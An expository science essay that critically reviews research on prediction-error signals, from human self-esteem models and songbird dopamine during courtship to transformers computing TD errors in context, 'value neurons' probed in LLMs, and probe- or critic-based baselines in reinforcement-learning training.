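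Low and colleagues developed the model on a discovery sample of 60 people, 39 of them from the 2017 scanning study. They then tested it on a confirmation sample of 61 people with very low or very high self-esteem. They compared models by the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), on which a lower score is better. The score falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter.

| Model | Discovery, median BIC | Discovery, mean | Confirmation, median | Confirmation, mean |
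|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | −24.2 | −121 | −53.7 | −292 |
| Earlier model | −19.3 | −19.0 | −39.4 | −26.1 |
| Earlier model with S-shaped curve | 9.4 | −4.2 | 8.6 | 11.1 |

The belief model performed better in both samples. The S-shaped curve alone doesn't explain this, since adding it to the earlier model made that model worse (third row). The medians and means differ widely because the belief model did far better for about 10% of participants and about as well or slightly better for most of the others. Its advantage came from predicting the self-esteem ratings, and it was no better at predicting whether people would guess "liked" or "disliked".

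Low and colleagues compare self-esteem to a speedometer because good and bad surprises balance out when approval arrives at the expected rate, and one kind outweighs the other only while approval is above or below expectation. But the earlier model also adds up recent errors, and the 2017 paper had already described self-esteem as a read-out of recent change in social standing. The BIC comparison favours beliefs that carry their own uncertainty over single values. It doesn't test whether self-esteem tracks the rate of change in approval, as the title claims, or the level of approval. The 2017 finding that expected approval had no separate effect is better evidence on that question.

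In a side analysis, Low and colleagues tested whether momentary self-esteem depends on guessing correctly as well as on being liked. A participant who expects a harsh rater's dislike and then gets a thumbs-down has been rejected but has guessed correctly. They added a second prediction error to the earlier model, for whether the guess was right. In the discovery sample, the best model of this kind had a total BIC of −374.8, compared with −982.7 without the addition (lower is better). Momentary self-esteem therefore appeared to follow being liked, not being right. They treat this as exploratory because the task wasn't designed to test it and a lucky guess about a stranger is only a minor achievement.

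The three papers overlap heavily. Together they cover about 120 people, nearly all young adults, who did versions of the same task with fictitious raters.

### When a female arrives

Researchers can use zebra finches to compare a performer's own standard with an audience's reaction. A young male memorises an adult's song and practises for weeks, without being fed for it, until his own version matches. *Dopamine for performance evaluation* (Gadagkar, 2025) describes how Gadagkar and colleagues recorded midbrain dopamine neurons that project to Area X, a part of the striatum specialised for song. While the bird sang, they played a 50-millisecond burst of sound over one chosen syllable half the time. The neurons fired less after syllables with the burst and more after those without it, even though a syllable without the burst was just the bird's normal song.

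The size of the rise depended on what the bird expected. The researchers spoiled a second syllable only 20% of the time. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a spoiled one 0, the bird should expect 0.5 from the first syllable and 0.8 from the second, so clean versions should give errors of +0.5 and +0.2. The neurons did respond less to clean versions of the second syllable. Later optogenetic experiments tested whether activity in this pathway changes the song. When researchers stimulated the pathway each time the bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, the syllable's pitch rose over the following days.

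The bird was alone in all of these experiments. Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) added a female in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*. They used a fluorescent sensor and an optical fibre to measure dopamine release at 19 sites in Area X in 14 males, and at 9 sites in a nearby part of the striatum that isn't connected to the song system. Each site was one side of a bird's brain. As before, they spoiled one syllable half the time. Their error score is the standardised difference between the dopamine responses to clean and spoiled syllables.

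| Measurement | Area X | Nearby striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Error score, male singing alone | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| Error score, male singing to a female | 3.4 | No error signal |
| Response to her calls while he sings | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Response to her calls while he is silent | 1.9 | 1.7 |

With a female present, the error signal in Area X fell by more than half. The rise after a clean syllable shrank by 64% on average and the dip after a spoiled one by 27%, though the change in the dip varied greatly between sites. Eight individually identified dopamine neurons showed a similar reduction in firing. In the Zuckerman Institute's *How an Audience Changes a Songbird's Brain*, Gadagkar suggests that self-evaluation might be "dialed down or switched off" during a performance. The Area X results fit "dialed down" better, since the signal shrank but didn't disappear.

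The female's calls, which biologists regard as friendly feedback that helps a pair to bond, triggered strong dopamine release in the male's Area X, but only during his song. Roeser and colleagues also played recorded calls, knocks and bursts of the distorting sound while males sang to females. None of these reliably triggered release, so the response isn't just surprise at a noise. Unlike a recording, however, a live call may come with movements that the male can see.

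Courtship also weakened the dopamine response, in both regions, to a light that signaled when water was available. The males were thirsty, but they mostly ignored the light when they sang to a female. The weaker song signal therefore looks like one part of a general shift in priorities.

Nobody has shown that the male's dopamine response to the female's calls is an approval-prediction error. Roeser and colleagues didn't vary how often the male could expect a call, so the response might follow the call itself, as a reward signal would. The missing experiment would apply the two-syllable test to the audience. A male would sing to one female who usually answers and another who seldom does, and researchers would check whether the second female's calls release more dopamine.

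Even so, the experiment shows that one pathway can switch from evaluating the bird's song to responding to the audience. A researcher who recorded only solitary birds would miss this switch and conclude that Area X's dopamine input simply monitors song quality. A signal that tracks correctness in a language model could likewise behave differently when the prompt includes an audience.

### Where the switch happens

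The dopamine neurons might receive the same information about the song in both settings but respond to it differently, or the change might already be present in auditory areas. In *Auditory cortical feedback signals are modulated during songbird courtship*, Jones and colleagues looked for such a change in the auditory pallium, the bird's counterpart of auditory cortex, which connects indirectly to the dopamine neurons.

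They recorded 147 neurons in 11 males. By their strictest test, 48 responded to the distorted syllable in at least one setting, and 13 of those responded differently when a female was present. Some neurons responded less to the distortion, some more, and some only when she was there. This mixture doesn't explain why the dopamine neurons uniformly respond less. The reduction probably arises later on the route or in the dopamine neurons themselves, but its source is still unknown. Roeser and colleagues suggest that the hypothalamus may help set the animal's priorities.

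The auditory evidence also has problems. One of the paper's reviewers calls it "moderate rather than conclusive", partly because the researchers always recorded the solitary song first and the courtship song later, sometimes after several hours. Drift in the neurons or the recordings could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of the audience. A neuron may also respond to the distortion because it responds to any sound of that kind, in which case it isn't signalling an error.

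It is also unclear whether the female's feedback shapes the male's song through dopamine, and Gadagkar lists this as an open question. Her feedback does seem to matter for learning. In *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches* (2024), young males copied a tutor's recorded song better when they heard it with a female present than when they heard it alone. Her calls also changed activity in HVC, an area that helps to produce song. In adults, the dopamine response to spoiled syllables is backed by evidence that dopamine changes the song, but there is no such evidence yet for the response to a female's calls.

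## Can a transformer compute prediction errors from rewards in its prompt?

The birds and people above learned by changing the connections between their neurons, but a deployed language model's weights stay fixed. Anything it learns from rewards during a conversation must therefore come from computation in the forward pass. Two papers released in 2024 and published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025 started this line of work. Wang and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer can do TD learning on rewards listed in its prompt. Demircan and colleagues looked for TD errors inside Llama 3 70B while it did small tasks described in text.

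### A transformer built to do TD learning

The proof concerns a task called policy evaluation. An agent follows a fixed policy, and the network has to estimate the value of some state from a record of the agent's steps. Each step consists of a state s, a reward r and the next state s′. Every state has a list of features φ(s), and the value estimate multiplies these by coefficients w and adds them up: V(s) = w·φ(s). Batch TD learning computes the TD error δ for every recorded step, then applies the average correction:

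w ← w + α × average of δφ(s)

Suppose the record has two steps. The agent moved from A to B for no reward, then from B to the end of the game for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 1 for B and 0.9 for A. Let A have the features (1, 0), B the features (0, 1) and the end of the game (0, 0). To ask for the value of A, we give the network this matrix:

| | Step A→B | Step B→end | Query: A |
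|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the state, φ(s) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Discounted features of the next state, γφ(s′) | 0, 0.9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Reward, r | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Attention updates a column by adding a weighted sum of information from the recorded columns. Wang and colleagues choose the network's weights so that only the bottom row ever changes. Column i takes the bottom entry of each recorded step j, multiplies it by

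φ(sⱼ) · [γφ(s′ᵢ) − φ(sᵢ)]

and divides by the number of steps. In this example, the multiplier is 0.9 if step i leads into the state where step j began, and −1 if both began in the same state.

The first layer starts with only one nonzero bottom entry, the 1 under B→end. The A→B column leads into B, so its entry gains 0.9 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.45. The B→end column has a multiplier of −1 for itself, so its entry falls from 1 to 0.5. The query column has a multiplier of 0 for B→end, so its entry stays at 0. In the second layer, the query column has a multiplier of −1 for A→B, so its entry becomes −1 × 0.45 ÷ 2 = −0.225. The network's output is this entry with the sign flipped, so the estimate for A is now 0.225.

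| Layers completed | Bottom entry, A→B | Bottom entry, B→end | V(A) | V(B), if we had asked about B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

The bottom row starts as the rewards and becomes the TD errors. After one layer, the error on A→B should be 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which matches the entry in its column. Each further layer performs one more update, and the estimates for A and B approach 0.9 and 1. The reward's effect on the estimates also moves back from B to A over a few layers, much as the dopamine burst moved from the juice to the light over several days.

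So a TD error can be an activation that a network computes and uses, not just a difference that a researcher calculates afterwards. The algebra doesn't depend on what the rewards measure, so if the bottom row held a user's ratings, the same weights would compute errors in predicting those ratings.

The layout doesn't carry over directly to a chatbot. In the example, the column for the first step took in 0.45 from the column for the second. Attention in a model like Llama passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model would have to compute the sum for the first step at some later token.

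### What training finds

To test whether training would produce a construction of this kind, Wang and colleagues trained three-layer networks, with the same weights in every layer, on random tasks. Each task had ten states in a chain, with random rewards, features and transition probabilities, and the prompt listed 30 steps. The training program used its own TD errors to push the network towards accurate value estimates, but didn't constrain how the forward pass reached them. After 4,000 tasks, the learned weights closely matched the construction, apart from their overall scale.

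The match is impressive because training consistently produced TD, though slightly different weights would have implemented another method, the residual gradient. That method also uses the TD error but corrects the estimates for both the old state and the new one.

TD learning appeared only when the tasks varied enough. It did not appear if the transition probabilities or the features stayed the same across tasks, presumably because the network could store much of the answer in its weights. With more complicated dynamics, from a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, TD learning did appear after 10,000 tasks, with some noise in the weights.

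The architecture also mattered. A recurrent network, which reads tokens one by one into a running memory, improved its estimates during training, but giving it a longer record made them worse. A TD update has to multiply information from different tokens, which attention does routinely. Wang and colleagues prove that a recurrent network without nonlinear steps can't do TD learning, because it can only add up separate contributions from each token.

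The theorem about why training leads to TD is much weaker than the experimental results. It proves only that once a single layer's weights enter a certain set, the average training update keeps them there. It doesn't prove that they will enter the set, which is also broader than the weights known to implement TD. A single layer also starts with every value estimate at zero, so γV(s′) − V(s) is zero and the "error" is simply the reward. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the comparison with an earlier prediction, which is the part of TD learning that matters most here.

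### Fewer simplifications

Later papers have removed some of these restrictions. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) proves that the TD weights globally minimize several training losses. It also proves that the error in the value estimate approaches zero as the network gets deeper. That proof replaces the agent's record with a prompt that lists every state once, along with the exact average of what follows it. Although the TD weights minimize these losses, training isn't guaranteed to find them, especially since other weights may do equally well.

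The construction above was also restricted to linear attention. Standard transformers pass attention scores through softmax, a function that makes them positive and sum to 1. The construction has negative multipliers, so it can't simply switch to softmax. When Wang and colleagues trained softmax networks, the value estimates were close to TD's but responded differently to changes in the query.

*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction for softmax attention. Each recorded TD error now affects a state's estimate according to how similar that state is to the one where the error occurred. The paper proves that the estimates converge as layers are added, provided enough of each state's attention goes to records of that same state. At γ = 0.9, that share must exceed 95%, which is close to treating every state as unrelated to the others. The layer also needs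 an extra operation that copies results from each column to the one before it, so it still differs from the transformers used in chatbots.

Both constructions only evaluate a policy. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) shows that one layer of linear attention can also perform the updates that improve a policy. One example is SARSA, a TD method that updates its estimates of action values using the action the agent takes next. The prompt includes the current coefficients w, the layer outputs new ones, and ordinary code uses them to choose the next actions.

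The paper also proves that training converges to the right weights if it starts close enough to them and the tasks are varied enough. The other papers prove less about training. But the training target here was the SARSA update itself, so it is less surprising that the network learned TD than it would be if it had been trained to predict values.

### Llama plays for points

Nobody designed Llama 3 70B to estimate values, and its prompts contain sentences instead of columns. Demircan and colleagues had it play a game with two choices per episode. The first choice, left or right, led to an apple or an orange and earned no points. The second, also left or right, ended the episode with a number of points that depended on both choices. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with the run's history in its prompt. A random policy made the choices in the first seven episodes of each run so that Llama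 would see a range of outcomes.

Llama scored well above chance and often found the best pair of choices. The smaller 8B version stayed roughly at chance.

The researchers then fitted simple learning models to Llama's choices and compared them by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns the observed choices higher probability. Q-learning, which applies TD learning to action values, scored 2729. A version with γ = 0, which ignores future rewards, scored 2864. A model that repeats frequent choices scored 5745, worse than guessing.

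The small gap between the first two makes an average run about four times as probable under Q-learning, and a paired test across the runs gives p = 0.001. The two models differ only in how they learn about the first choice of each episode. That choice never earns points immediately, so a short-sighted learner has nothing to learn about it, while a Q-learner values it for the points it leads to. Nothing follows the reward for the second choice, so both models learn about that choice in the same way.

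To look for the error itself, Demircan and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the token just before each choice and trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 layers. They added versions of the game in which the points, or the result of the first choice, changed halfway through a run, because these changes produce large TD errors. The best match was a feature in layer 34, whose activity correlated at 0.58 with the Q-learning model's TD error. Its activity jumped when something unexpected happened, whether an unusual reward or the wrong fruit.

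A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation, and it is the highest from a search through 80 layers. The researchers compared the feature with the TD error averaged over the last four steps, a window they chose because it fitted Llama's behaviour and activations well. This is a weaker test than those dopamine researchers use. In the standard game, for example, the points become predictable late in a run, so a feature that tracks TD error should then be equally active after a large reward and a small one. The correlation alone doesn't show whether this happens.

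Setting the layer-34 feature to zero before every choice made Llama earn significantly less and made its choices less like Q-learning. Zeroing the feature in that layer least correlated with the TD error didn't make its choices less like Q-learning. Multiplying the TD feature by −10 also made later features match Q-values and TD errors less closely, as one would expect if later layers use the TD feature to compute both.

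The control feature has almost no correlation with the TD error, so it may do very little in this game. A better control would be an equally active feature that tracks something else, such as the points just received. Llama also makes its choice at the token where the researchers removed the TD-error feature, so the lower score could come from a disrupted choice, disrupted learning, or both.

### Errors that belong to another agent

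For the second task, the researchers trained 50 Q-learning agents to cross a 5 × 5 grid, where an agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every other move. Llama read the record of an agent's moves and rewards and predicted each next move, instead of choosing moves itself. Its predictions improved as the record grew, and they were better with the true rewards than with random ones, so Llama was using the rewards as well as the pattern of moves.

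Some features again tracked Q-values and TD errors, generally most closely those of the agent that had produced the record. The researchers zeroed four features in four different layers, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with that agent's TD error. Llama's predictions became significantly worse, while zeroing control features made hardly any difference.

A TD error inside a language model can therefore reflect whether things are going better or worse than expected for an agent whose behaviour the model is predicting, which makes it harder to say whose value the signal represents. The prompt makes this slightly ambiguous because it describes the agent's moves as things that "you" do. Testing Llama on a record of two named players with different goals would show whether it computes a separate error for each.

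A reviewer suggested that Llama might simply look up what the agent did in its best episode and predict the same moves again. On the original grid, where every episode had the same starting point, a model that did this made predictions very similar to Llama's. The researchers then tried a 7 × 7 grid with random starting points. The look-up model's predictions stayed around chance, while Llama still learned to predict the agent's moves. In both grids, features correlated better with Q-values than with the look-up model's values. These results count against the look-up explanation, but Llama could instead be planning a route on an internal map of the grid, which would also work from a new starting point and requires no TD errors.

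### Errors without rewards

The third task had no points or goals. Demircan and colleagues arranged 15 words into three groups of five and linked each word to four others, mostly within its own group. They generated a sequence of 401 words by moving at random along the links, and Llama predicted each next word. Each word had four equally likely successors, so the best possible accuracy was 25%, and Llama averaged 24.3%.

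TD learning can apply here because it can predict any quantity that adds up over time. The successor representation is a table M(s, x) that gives the expected number of visits to x when starting from s, with later visits discounted. Its TD error has one entry for every possible x:

δ(x) = [1 if s is x, otherwise 0] + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x)

A visit to x replaces the reward. Suppose M(cake, gift) is 0.2, M(horse, gift) is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. A step from "cake" to "horse" then gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.25 in the entry for "gift". The error is positive because "gift" is now more likely to turn up soon.

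Llama might instead just count which word follows which, so the paper compared the successor representation with a table of transition probabilities, and its TD error with a measure of how unexpected the next word was.

| Quantity | Highest correlation with Llama's features |
|---|---|
| Successor representation | 0.62 |
| Transition probabilities | 0.49 |
| TD error for the successor representation | 0.60 |
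| Surprise at the next word | 0.18 |

The first two rows are weak evidence for TD learning. If T is the table of transition probabilities, the successor representation equals I + γT + γ²T² + …, where I counts the starting visit, so a network that had counted transitions could compute it without any TD errors. The last two rows are stronger evidence. A next-word predictor might well carry a signal of surprise, but the feature that matched the TD error was clearly a different signal.

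Zeroing the best-matching feature, in layer 64, cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% and distorted the grouping of words in the next layer. However, the researchers don't report zeroing a control feature for comparison, and the correlation with the TD error recovered quickly in later layers.

Finding a TD-like error in a language model thus doesn't show that the error concerns reward. The same problem arises with approval. If x were the event that a user expresses approval, M(s, x) would have the same form as a value estimate for approval, but a network might use it only to predict what the user will write.

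### Other models and other strategies

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, but not the ablations, so the causal evidence comes from Llama alone. Neither model played the two-step game as well as Llama, and Q-learning described their choices less accurately, but both had features that correlated with values and TD errors. The results for the grid and the word sequence closely matched Llama's.

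The researchers also trained new autoencoders for each task, so they can't tell whether the same feature represents the error in all three. They haven't traced how Llama computes the error, so it's unknown whether the model does anything like the layer-by-layer updates in the proof.

A transformer can also learn well from rewards in its prompt without standard TD learning. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to pick the best move in unfamiliar grids and branching mazes, given a record of earlier exploration. In the grids, it performed almost perfectly once the record contained a single reward, while Q-learners trained on the same record did much worse. In over 60% of test runs, the transformer also took shortcuts that weren't in the record, compared with 2% for a policy that moved at random.

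Fang and Rajan examined the network's activations and found that it computed intermediate results while reading the record, stored them at the tokens for past steps, and retrieved them when it had to choose a move. This matches neither standard value learning nor standard planning. It doesn't contradict the proof, because they trained the network on correct moves instead of value estimates, but it does make good play poor evidence that a network computes TD errors.

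Their mazes suggest a sharper behavioural test of how Llama learns. If an agent visits a place only after finding the last reward, its record contains no path from that place back to the reward, so ordinary Q-learning can't assign the place a useful value. Starting from such places, the Q-learner did poorly and the transformer did better, apparently because the transformer had learned that moves can be reversed. If Llama also did well from such places, Q-learning on the recorded steps could not fully explain how it learns.

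## Do language models estimate their chance of success while they reason?

Demircan and colleagues gave Llama games that listed the points after every choice. A maths problem has no such record, so a model that estimates its chance of solving one must rely on what it learned in training. Xu and colleagues report that a few coordinates of the residual stream encode such an estimate, and that a few encode its TD error. They have good evidence that the activations contain some information about success, but much weaker evidence that the model uses this information or that there is a separate error signal.

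### Reading a value from the activations

Their reason for expecting a value estimate comes from an idealised learner that prefers better actions but keeps some randomness. Its policy π satisfies

log π(a|s) = [Q(s,a) − V(s)] / τ,

where τ sets the amount of randomness. A good policy therefore contains information about values, but only about differences between them. Adding 1 to every Q-value in a state also adds 1 to V(s), and the policy stays the same. A model could choose every token well without representing its overall chance of success. Xu and colleagues offer the equation as motivation and not as proof, so the case rests on their experiments.

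The researchers had language models answer maths problems and fed the activations from one layer into a probe, a small network with 1,024 hidden units and a single output, V. They trained the probe to minimise the sum of the squared TD errors over each answer because they wanted estimates that stay consistent from one step to the next. A probe trained only to predict the final result could rely on fixed features of the question.

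As printed, this loss penalises every change in the estimates, including justified ones, so it flattens the differences between them. Suppose an answer is equally likely to reach state B, which always leads to a correct result, or state C, which never does. The true values are 0.5 at the start, 1 at B and 0 at C, but the estimates that minimise the loss are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. Ordinary TD learning avoids this by adjusting only the older estimate. The flattening matters little for the main test, which uses only the ranking of the estimates.

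For that test, the researchers read the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They scored it by AUC, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a randomly chosen question the model goes on to answer correctly than to a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

The probe's average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a probe trained on the harder MATH500 problems had an AUC of 0.692, compared with 0.661 for question length and 0.640 for the model's own stated confidence. So the probe picks up some information beyond question length, but not much. At the end of an answer, its AUC was mostly above 0.8, but by then the activations can reflect all of the model's working.

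To find out which coordinates the probe needed, Xu and colleagues added up the absolute weights from each coordinate to the probe's hidden units and dropped the coordinates with the smallest totals. The AUC barely fell even after they dropped 99% of the coordinates. In a model with 3,584 coordinates per layer, that leaves about 36, which they call "value neurons".

The flat curve shows that a few coordinates are enough. That isn't very surprising, since the chance of a correct answer is a single number, as the researchers point out. The curve doesn't show that the other 99% of coordinates lack the information. To show that, someone would have to remove the chosen coordinates, train a new probe on the rest, and find that it fails.

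Many of these results also come from layers 2 to 4. A network can't have done much computation on a maths problem by its second layer, so an estimate at that layer probably relies mostly on surface clues to difficulty.

The curves also stayed flat for coding and instruction-following tasks, and for Llama and Phi models as well as Qwen. The researchers then compared a base Qwen model with two versions that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning. When they kept 1% of coordinates, about 44% of those kept for the base model were also kept for each trained version, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Whatever the probe detects was therefore largely present before any training on rewards.

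### Switching the coordinates off

Xu and colleagues zeroed 1% of the coordinates in layers 2, 3, 4 and 5 of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each in a separate run. The intact model solved 75.2% of MATH500, and the table gives its accuracy after zeroing. Wanda is a standard method for judging which parts of a network matter from the sizes of weights and activations. The column for a probe trained on the final result comes from the paper's first version.

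| Layer | Chosen by the value probe | Chosen by a probe trained on the final result | Chosen by Wanda | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 69.0% | 48.2% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 53.6% | 67.0% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 74.4% |

A model that had only lost its estimate of its chance of success should still solve easy problems. The 1.2% accuracy in the first column looks more like a general breakdown.

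The second column also fits poorly with the value interpretation. Both probes learn to predict success, so both should find the coordinates that carry the estimate. Yet removing the coordinates chosen by the second probe lowered performance by 9 points on average, compared with 55 for the first. The first version of the paper concluded that TD training finds coordinates that are more critical to reasoning. If so, a coordinate's importance for reasoning depends on more than how well it predicts success. The TD loss compares neighbouring tokens, so it may favour coordinates that stay steady throughout an answer and that the network needs for some other purpose.

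Zeroing the value neurons may hurt accuracy because they include coordinates with unusually large activations. Xu and colleagues tested this in layer 2 by zeroing several sets of such coordinates. The most damaging set, known as "rogue dimensions", cut accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. This makes the explanation less likely for layer 2, but accuracy collapsed in layer 5, which this comparison doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues also leave open whether probes trained on different sets of answers would select the same coordinates.

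They also tested whether the damage was specific to reasoning. Zeroing the layer-2 value neurons cut accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC, a set of science questions. Accuracy changed little on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. The researchers suggest that these neurons may be specifically related to reward.

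But recalling a fact can succeed or fail just as a proof can, so a value estimate applies to both. The result suggests that these coordinates matter for reasoning, which they could do without encoding a value estimate. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons selected, without reference to reward, for their role in formal reasoning. Ablating them reduced accuracy on formal reasoning by 32.0% and did much less harm in other domains.

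Length could also contribute. If an ablation gave each token a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error that ruins the answer, a 500-token solution would avoid such an error about 61% of the time, and a five-token answer would avoid it 99.5% of the time.

### The "dopamine neurons"

The second probe is meant to read the TD error. Xu and colleagues split each answer into paragraphs, had the model finish the answer several times from each paragraph break, and used the share of correct results as the value at that point. If 3 of 10 completions are correct before a paragraph and 8 of 10 after it, the TD error for that paragraph is +0.5 (ignoring the discount). They averaged the activations over each paragraph and trained a probe of the same design to predict these errors.

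The labels therefore come from outside the model. A single forward pass has no access to the alternative endings, so the probe can succeed only if the activations contain something that tracks the result. This makes the labels a fair but noisy standard. With 16 completions at each break, the difference between two estimates of an unchanged 50% chance would have a standard deviation of about 0.18.

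The researchers trained and scored the probe only on paragraphs where the error was larger than 0.3 in either direction, which is reasonable because smaller errors may be noise. Even so, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual errors on MATH500 was 0.281 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). This was the highest correlation among the four thresholds they tried. With a threshold of 0.1, it was 0.152.

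The filter does more than remove noise. It also discards the paragraphs that would distinguish a prediction error from a value estimate. Before training the probe, the researchers subtracted each coordinate's average over the whole answer and rescaled it. Consider an ordinary value signal treated in this way, in an answer that starts with a 20% chance of success and takes a lucky turn in its third paragraph (rescaling wouldn't change the signs):

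| Paragraph | Chance of success afterwards | TD error | Value minus its average over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | +0.2 | +0.4 |

Only paragraph 3 passes the filter, and there the value and the prediction error are both positive. If the answer had gone wrong in paragraph 3, both would be negative. In paragraph 4 nothing unexpected happens, so the prediction error should return to zero while the value stays high. The filter removes this contrast from the data. Neuroscientists relied on the same contrast when they found that dopamine neurons stop responding to expected juice.

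The average also covers the whole answer, so the probe's input for an early paragraph depends partly on text the model had not yet written. A signal that the model could use while reasoning can't depend on later text.

Xu and colleagues got better results in a practical test, where they used the probe to score reasoning steps and guide a search for a good solution. The search reached 72.3% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for picking steps at random. On GSM8K, a probe trained on MATH500 reached 94.4%, compared with 90.7% for random picks and 92.8% for an existing method of scoring steps. So the activations contain usable information about which steps are good. However, steps that continue the same text share the same earlier estimate V(s), so ranking them by V(s′) − V(s) gives the same order as ranking them by V(s′). A pure value signal would therefore guide the search equally well.

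Finally, the researchers used the value probe to choose 20% of the coordinates in earlier layers, zeroed them, and plotted the activity of one "dopamine neuron" during an answer. The peaks and troughs in its activity moved, whereas zeroing a random 20% made little difference. They take this as a sign that the two kinds of neuron form one system. But zeroing 1% ruined the smaller model's maths, so zeroing 20% would probably disturb most later activity, whether or not it was related to reward.

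### How the claims changed

The first version of the paper used a weaker method to find dopamine neurons. For each coordinate, the researchers took its highest smoothed activation in answers that succeeded unexpectedly and its lowest in answers that failed unexpectedly. They used the difference as a score and kept the 50 highest-scoring coordinates in each layer. Almost any fluctuating signal would get a positive score, because its high point is above its average and its low point is below it. The researchers did not compare the high points in successes with the high points in failures.

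After that, the evidence was mostly plots of single answers, in which coordinate 1517 of layer 5 rose at a key insight and fell at a mistake. The first version still described these plots as "revealing the existence of dopamine neurons", while acknowledging that it left quantitative measurement for later.

The later version adds the probe, the correlation and many of the controls, and its wording is more careful. It says that value neurons "might be" related to reward, and describes the ablations as "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence". It also says that the neuroscience terms are an analogy and don't establish a biological correspondence. But the abstract still claims causal evidence that the neurons encode reward-related information. The limitations section acknowledges Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but doesn't give its results.

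### Training a model on its own estimate

Better evidence that activations predict success comes from work that uses the prediction. POISE, the training method in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, gets its baseline from a probe because a separate critic roughly doubles the resources needed for training, and averaging many answers to each prompt leaves room for fewer different prompts.

The POISE probe is linear, so it can compute less on its own than a two-layer probe. Its inputs are activations from the end of the prompt and the end of the model's reasoning, plus statistics on how uncertain the model was about each token. It is trained to predict the average reward of the model's *other* answers to the same prompt.

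Setting an answer's baseline from its own activations would undermine training. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. With a baseline of 0.5, a correct answer gets a training signal of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. If the probe can detect from the activations that this answer is correct, the baseline rises towards 1 and the signal shrinks towards 0, so the model learns little from its success. POISE therefore generates two answers per prompt and sets each one's baseline from the activations of the other. In a comparison on seven maths benchmarks, the full method averaged 50.1%, and a version without this swap averaged 40.7%.

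In the same comparison, training with a full-sized critic that estimates a value at every token scored 49.3%, so the probe was at least as useful and needed less compute. In broader tests on 17 benchmarks, POISE averaged 58.1% with one model and 49.9% with another, while DAPO, a leading method that averages over many answers, scored 56.8% and 48.0%. The probe's accuracy stayed stable throughout training because the program kept refitting it on recent answers.

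This is solid evidence that activations contain an estimate of how often the model succeeds on a given prompt, across maths, coding, tool use and instruction following. It provides little information about how that estimate changes while the model reasons. The probe's training target is the same at every point in an answer, so a probe that learned it perfectly would give the same output before and after a mistake in the third paragraph. The evidence also doesn't show that the model uses the estimate, since the training program reads the probe.

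### Estimates improve when the critic sees other attempts

In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter critic to estimate a model's chance of success step by step. The critic's prompt contained a partial answer and up to 31 other attempts at the same problem, each labelled with its reward. These attempts help the critic judge both what earns a reward and what the model being evaluated tends to do next.

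To check the critic, Manvi and colleagues picked nine points in each of 16 answers and had the model finish the answer eight times from each point. They report the squared difference between the critic's estimate and the share of completions that were correct:

| Part of the answer | Without other attempts | With other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
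| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the middle of an answer, the ordinary critic did worse than a critic that always guessed 0.5, whose squared error could never exceed 0.25, even though the ordinary critic's only purpose was to estimate values. Some of the remaining error comes from the test itself, because eight completions give only a rough measure of the true chance (a variance of about 0.03 when that chance is 50%). Still, this critic was least reliable in the middle of an answer, where a prediction error would be most interesting.

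Giving the critic the correct answer helped less than giving it the other attempts, because the answer shows what counts as success but not how the model is likely to proceed. More attempts kept improving the predictions, with diminishing returns. The prediction loss was proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power −0.16, so doubling the number cut the loss by about 10%.

The better estimates improved training. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, has a setting λ that controls how much training relies on the value estimates. Near 1, the final result dominates. At 0, the training signal for each token is just V(s′) − V(s), the TD error. On the AIME 2025 maths competition, the untrained model scored 9.5%. With an ordinary critic, PPO reached 17.3% at λ = 0.99 but only 11.5% at λ = 0. With the better-informed critic, it reached 16.6% at λ = 0.99 and 29.3% at λ = 0. TD errors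 in the middle of an answer can therefore indicate very well which tokens helped, provided that the value estimates are accurate.

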